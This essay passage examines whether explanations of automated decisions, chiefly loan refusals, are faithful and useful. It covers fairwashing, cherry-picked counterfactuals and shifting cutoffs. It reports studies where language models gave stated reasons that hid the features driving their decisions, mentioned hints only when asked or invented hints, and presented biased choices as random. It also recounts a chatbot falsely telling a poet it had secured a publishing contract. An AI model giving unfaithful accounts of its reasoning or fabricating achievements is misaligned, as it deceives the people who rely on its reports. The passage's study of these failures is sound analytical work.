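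The empty explanations left people no more satisfied with the practice than no explanation did, so it is doubtful that they soothe people. Other experiments suggest that they can even backfire. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of image-recognition software when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus reasons than when it gave none.

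The source of an explanation may also matter. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when people thought a machine had. If that holds for refusal letters, a loan officer's signature could make an empty reason more convincing.

### Fair-looking accounts of unfair models

A detailed explanation can still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what actually produced the decision. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company could produce such an explanation on purpose. They wrote a program, LaundryML, that takes an unfair model and searches for a short list of rules that mostly agrees with the model but looks fairer. It tries to make this total as small as possible:

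(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the model give different results. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable results. Raising β gives more weight to making the rules look fair and less to making them agree with the model, while λ keeps the list short enough to read.

Suppose a bank's software approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The bank publishes a rule that would refuse five of the approved men and approve five of the refused women. Under the rule, 55 men and 45 women would be approved, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20. Yet the rule agrees with the software about 190 of the 200 applicants, so most people who checked their own result against it would find that it matched.

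LaundryML did something similar with real data. A model trained on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 had a 13-point gap between men and women. The program found a list of rules with a gap of less than 6 points that matched the model's predictions for 91% of people. It did worse on criminal records from Florida, where the rules that cut the racial gap from 17 points to 8 matched the model's predictions only 75% of the time, a mismatch that an auditor who compared the two should notice.

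A company's task is easier if it answers complaints one at a time, because each explanation has to match only one decision. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable prediction from the census model. For each woman, LaundryML found rules that gave the same result as the model and showed no gap between men and women among the people most like her.

In a later paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the test on four datasets, including the records of about 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users. On the credit data, their explanations could halve the measured unfairness while agreeing with the model more than 90% of the time. The models for that data had gaps of only 1 to 4 points to begin with, so there was little unfairness to hide. More worryingly, the manipulated explanations worked about as well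 for new people, and even for other models, which makes the manipulation hard to detect.

A company can also mislead people with true explanations by choosing which ones to reveal. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned up to 10,000 euros more and worked two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Alice gets a raise, reapplies after two years and receives the loan. Bob's explanation gives her recourse but hides her grounds for a discrimination complaint.

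An auditor might catch Bob if he had promised to report whichever explanation changes the fewest features, but he can choose his principle after seeing the possible explanations. In another of the paper's examples, a woman of 30 on a temporary contract earns 25,000 euros. She would get the loan if she earned 3,000 euros more and were a man, or if she earned 1,000 euros more, had a permanent contract and were a year older. The first alternative changes fewer features. The second is closer on a common measure of distance, so a lender who claims to use that measure can report that one and never mention sex. Hinns and colleagues found that auditors often could not detect such choices, even with full access to the procedure, because honest explanations vary so much. They recommend standard procedures that others can reproduce, so that a lender would have to commit to one before seeing which explanations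 it would rather hide.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a fluent reason for every refusal, but that reason is more generated text and may not describe what produced the decision. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a company that presents such text as an explanation is using a dark pattern, a design that tricks users.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models released in 2025 make decisions about job candidates, loans and university places. They changed one feature of an application at a time, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's written reasoning cited the feature. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved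 the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. The models did cite many other features that influenced their decisions, so their stated reasons were not always unfaithful.

Someone could ask the model what else influenced it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, placed hints in questions in more than 9,000 tests of 11 models. The models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, but reported noticing them when asked. When required to report hints, they also reported some that were not there. A model also does not always describe its preferences correctly when it brings them up itself. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models asked to pick an activity at random favoured some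 activities but usually presented the choice as random, or as their best attempt at randomness.

A rejected applicant can test some reasons herself. If the stated reason is that her file lacks proof of employment, she can send the proof and see whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this on small models choosing between possible answers to trivia questions. One model rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. The model chose that film when Rastogi added a sentence about the death, but not when the added sentence was unrelated.

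In one set of tests, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an unrelated sentence did, but in the other two sets the difference could have been chance. In a pilot, about a third of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. An applicant who received such a complaint could at least refute it by pointing to that fact in the profile.

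A loan officer's stated reasons may not be the real ones either. Software is easier to check in one respect, because a tester can submit the same application a thousand times with one sentence changed, which would be impractical with a loan officer. But the bank has to allow this test, and an applicant with only one application cannot run it.

### The cutoff moves

Even a faithful explanation can become useless if the bank later changes its rules. The applicant who scored 22 learned that two more years in her job would have brought her to the bank's cutoff of 30. Suppose she takes this as advice and stays for two more years. She still earns 40,000 euros, has now been in the job for four years and has the same two missed payments on her record, so she scores 20 + 16 − 6 = 30. But the bank has since raised the cutoff to 34, and it refuses her again.

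The bank did not lie to her, because a counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision at the time and promises nothing about the future. Her wait now depends on how fast the cutoff rises. She was 8 points short and gains 4 points a year. If the cutoff rises by *c* points a year, the gap closes by 4 − *c* points a year, so she needs

8 / (4 − *c*) years.

With a fixed cutoff, she would have needed two years. If the cutoff keeps rising by 2 points a year, she needs four, when both her score and the cutoff will be 38. If it rises by 4 points a year, she will never qualify, even though the bank could truthfully tell her each time she applied that two more years in the job would have been enough.

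Changing the formula can have the same effect as raising the cutoff. If the bank cuts the points for each year in the job from 4 to 2, her four years earn only 8 points and her score is 22 again.

Companies often have good reasons to change their models, and Aïvodji and colleagues (2021) note that companies do so frequently. A bank that expects a recession may need to lend more cautiously. But it could promise to apply the old rule for two years to anyone who followed its explanation. This promise would cost the bank money. If its profits and losses are the same as those of the bank with the 100 applicants, it loses an average of 30 euros on a borrower with an 18% risk of default. The bank could limit the cost by setting an end date in advance, and the applicant would know how long the advice was good for.

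Other explanations offer no recourse from the start. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan refused because the applicant does not have enough collateral, property the lender could take if she defaulted. Someone who needs a loan can rarely buy a house first to use as collateral.

### Whose fault is the refusal?

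Lima and colleagues are mainly concerned with blame. Companies explain decisions so that people can understand and respond to them. But someone who can do both seems to have some control over the system, and people tend to hold whoever is in control responsible. An explanation can therefore make the applicant seem partly to blame for being refused, although she did not choose the formula and can't change it. The company can encourage this impression by choosing explanations that focus on her conduct. This resembles agency laundering, except that the blame falls on the applicant instead of the algorithm.

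Suppose she leaves after one year for a better job at 48,000 euros. Her score falls to 24 + 0 − 6 = 18, and the bank can say that it told her to stay. Although she chose to leave, the bank decided to give 4 points for each year with the same employer, and it mentions only her choice in its letter.

Lima and colleagues argue this point but do not test it experimentally. The closest evidence comes from social media. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) reports that people were more satisfied with their feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed was not what they expected, they often held themselves responsible, even if the settings worked at random. A feed matters much less than a loan, and a setting invites people to act more directly than a letter does. Still, the finding makes it plausible that an applicant would blame herself for missing a score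 she had little power to reach.

Holding people responsible is sometimes fair. An applicant who could have paid her bills and didn't is responsible for her missed payments, and it would be condescending to pretend otherwise. The objection, as in Elish's account of moral crumple zones, is that people are blamed for more than they could control. Lima and colleagues would require developers to prefer models that people can understand from the outset, because these keep the designers' choices visible. They also want binding regulation, since a company could otherwise use explanations to argue that it doesn't need regulating.

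### The illusion of opting

An explanation may also influence what people want. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she makes a decision that will transform her life and that she can't undo, knowing which alternatives she is giving up. She drifts when she ends up in a new life through small steps, without noticing that she is committing herself. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting, so that people feel they are making important choices while they lose some of the ability to form, question and revise their own aims.

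Ji begins with a security guard in the Chinese province of Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, then told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It gave him a place to meet the agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to demand an explanation.

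Ji writes about guidance, not refusals, but a refusal that tells someone how to qualify is also guidance. The applicant who stays in her job for the sake of 8 points may turn down a post in another city or put off retraining. She makes these decisions herself, but she is arranging her life around a formula the bank may change. Ji thinks researchers who study recourse start too late, because they take the loan as the goal and study only how she can get it.

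Three demands follow from Ji's argument. AI systems should disclose what they can't predict and which values they assume. Their guidance should suit people's circumstances, especially those of people whom a mistake would harm most. And when guidance fails, the institutions behind it should help people recover the alternatives they gave up. In the applicant's case, a bank that had advised her to wait could at least reconsider her under the old cutoff.

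Ji accepts that parents, teachers and employers have always steered people towards some lives and away from others, but offers no measurements to show that AI weakens people's judgement more. One refused loan rarely transforms anyone's life. The worry is more serious if lenders, landlords and employers all rely on similar scores, because a person would then have to satisfy much the same formula to get a loan, a home or a job.

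Ji also summarises a philosophical account by Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, who define recourse as the ability to reverse unfavourable decisions across a range of circumstances, not just to find a way around one decision. By that standard the applicant never had recourse, because her plan worked only if the cutoff stayed at 30.

### Understanding without power

Explanations could still have value that these criticisms miss. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, describe agency as a process that starts with forethought, leads to an action and ends with the person observing the outcome. An explanation can improve the forethought, which makes it one of several possible first steps towards agency, but it can't supply the action or the observation of its outcome.

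Adenuga and Dodge list four things that determine how much control a person has: whether useful actions are open to her, how her actions relate to the outcome, whether she can predict what will happen, and whether she can trace its cause. A refusal letter can help her predict and trace outcomes, but it does not give her any new actions to take. They also note that questionnaires measure only the agency people believe they have. Adenuga and Dodge accept fake controls, such as pedestrian crossing buttons that do nothing, only where little is at stake and people also have some real control.

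A defender of explanations can reply that understanding a decision is worth having even without the power to change it, as Carmen Arroyo's case suggested. An applicant who learns that nothing she can do will satisfy a bank can stop blaming herself and try another one.

Partial recourse is still recourse. The applicant who reached 30 and met a cutoff of 34 now needs 4 more points, rather than the 12 she would need if she had made no progress. Another lender might accept her now, and four years in the same job will probably help her there too. It would be perverse for the bank to withhold the explanation because it could not guarantee that she would be approved.

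People can also use explanations together. Adenuga and Dodge describe how workers at Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, responded when it replaced a pay formula they understood with an opaque one. Workers sent screenshots of their pay records to an independent tool, the Shipt Calculator, which combined them and showed the workers how their pay had changed. No single worker could have learned this from one payslip. A thousand refused borrowers might likewise discover a pattern by comparing their letters.

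These are good replies to anyone who thinks an explanation is worthless if it gives people no power. But they do not justify an empty or unfaithful explanation, which gives people no understanding. A bank that offers partial recourse should describe it as partial, so that the applicant can decide whether the chance is worth two years of her life.

### One refusal letter

Each kind of failure suggests a question to ask about an explanation. Some explanations are empty or unfaithful, so the first question is whether the explanation reflects how the decision was made. Some are useless, so the second is whether the person can act on it. Some letters put the whole burden on the applicant, so the third is whether she can challenge the rule as well as change herself. A challenge that the bank can ignore gives her no control, so someone with power must be required to respond.

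Suppose that the first refusal came in this letter:

> Our automated scoring system gave your application a score of 22, and our minimum is 30. The main reason was your short time in your current job. Two more years there would have brought you to 30. If you have questions, please contact customer services.

The letter's account is only partly faithful. The score is correct, and two more years in the job would have brought her to 30. But it is doubtful that her short time in the job was "the main reason", because her missed payments set her further behind the average successful applicant. The letter leaves out the missed payments, so if they are someone else's, she won't find out. She could check all this herself with the formula. If the bank used a large neural network, she would have to rely on a regulator or an independent tester.

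She can act on the explanation by staying in her job, if her employer keeps her, which is more than many refusal letters offer. But the bank does not say how long the cutoff will stay at 30, and nothing she can do would get her the money this month. If the bank's rules allow a quicker route that includes clearing her missed payments, the letter could have mentioned it.

*Can she challenge the rule?* The letter gives her no way to do so, because it does not explain why time in a job should count. To pass, the letter would have to give the bank's reason and tell her how to argue that the reason is bad or does not apply to her.

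*Must someone with power respond?* Customer services probably can't change the decision, and the letter sets no deadline for an answer. If Article 22 of the GDPR covers the refusal, the letter also omits her rights under it. She needs an answer by a fixed date from someone who can approve the loan, and it must do more than repeat that 22 is less than 30. The person who answers should also have to pass on objections to the formula to whoever sets it.

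The most important question is whether the account is faithful, because if it is false, she may waste two years on bad advice or challenge a rule that the bank does not use. The order of the other questions depends on what she needs. Someone planning to buy a house in three years may care most about what she can do in the meantime, while someone who needs to pay for a funeral next week needs a person who can approve the loan.

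A letter could pass all four parts of the test and still contain a refusal, perhaps a justified one. Passing would also cost the bank money, and a full review of every small purchase on credit would not be worth the expense. But the bank could correct much of the account and the advice by rewriting the letter, though it would have to change how it handles complaints to pass the other two parts.
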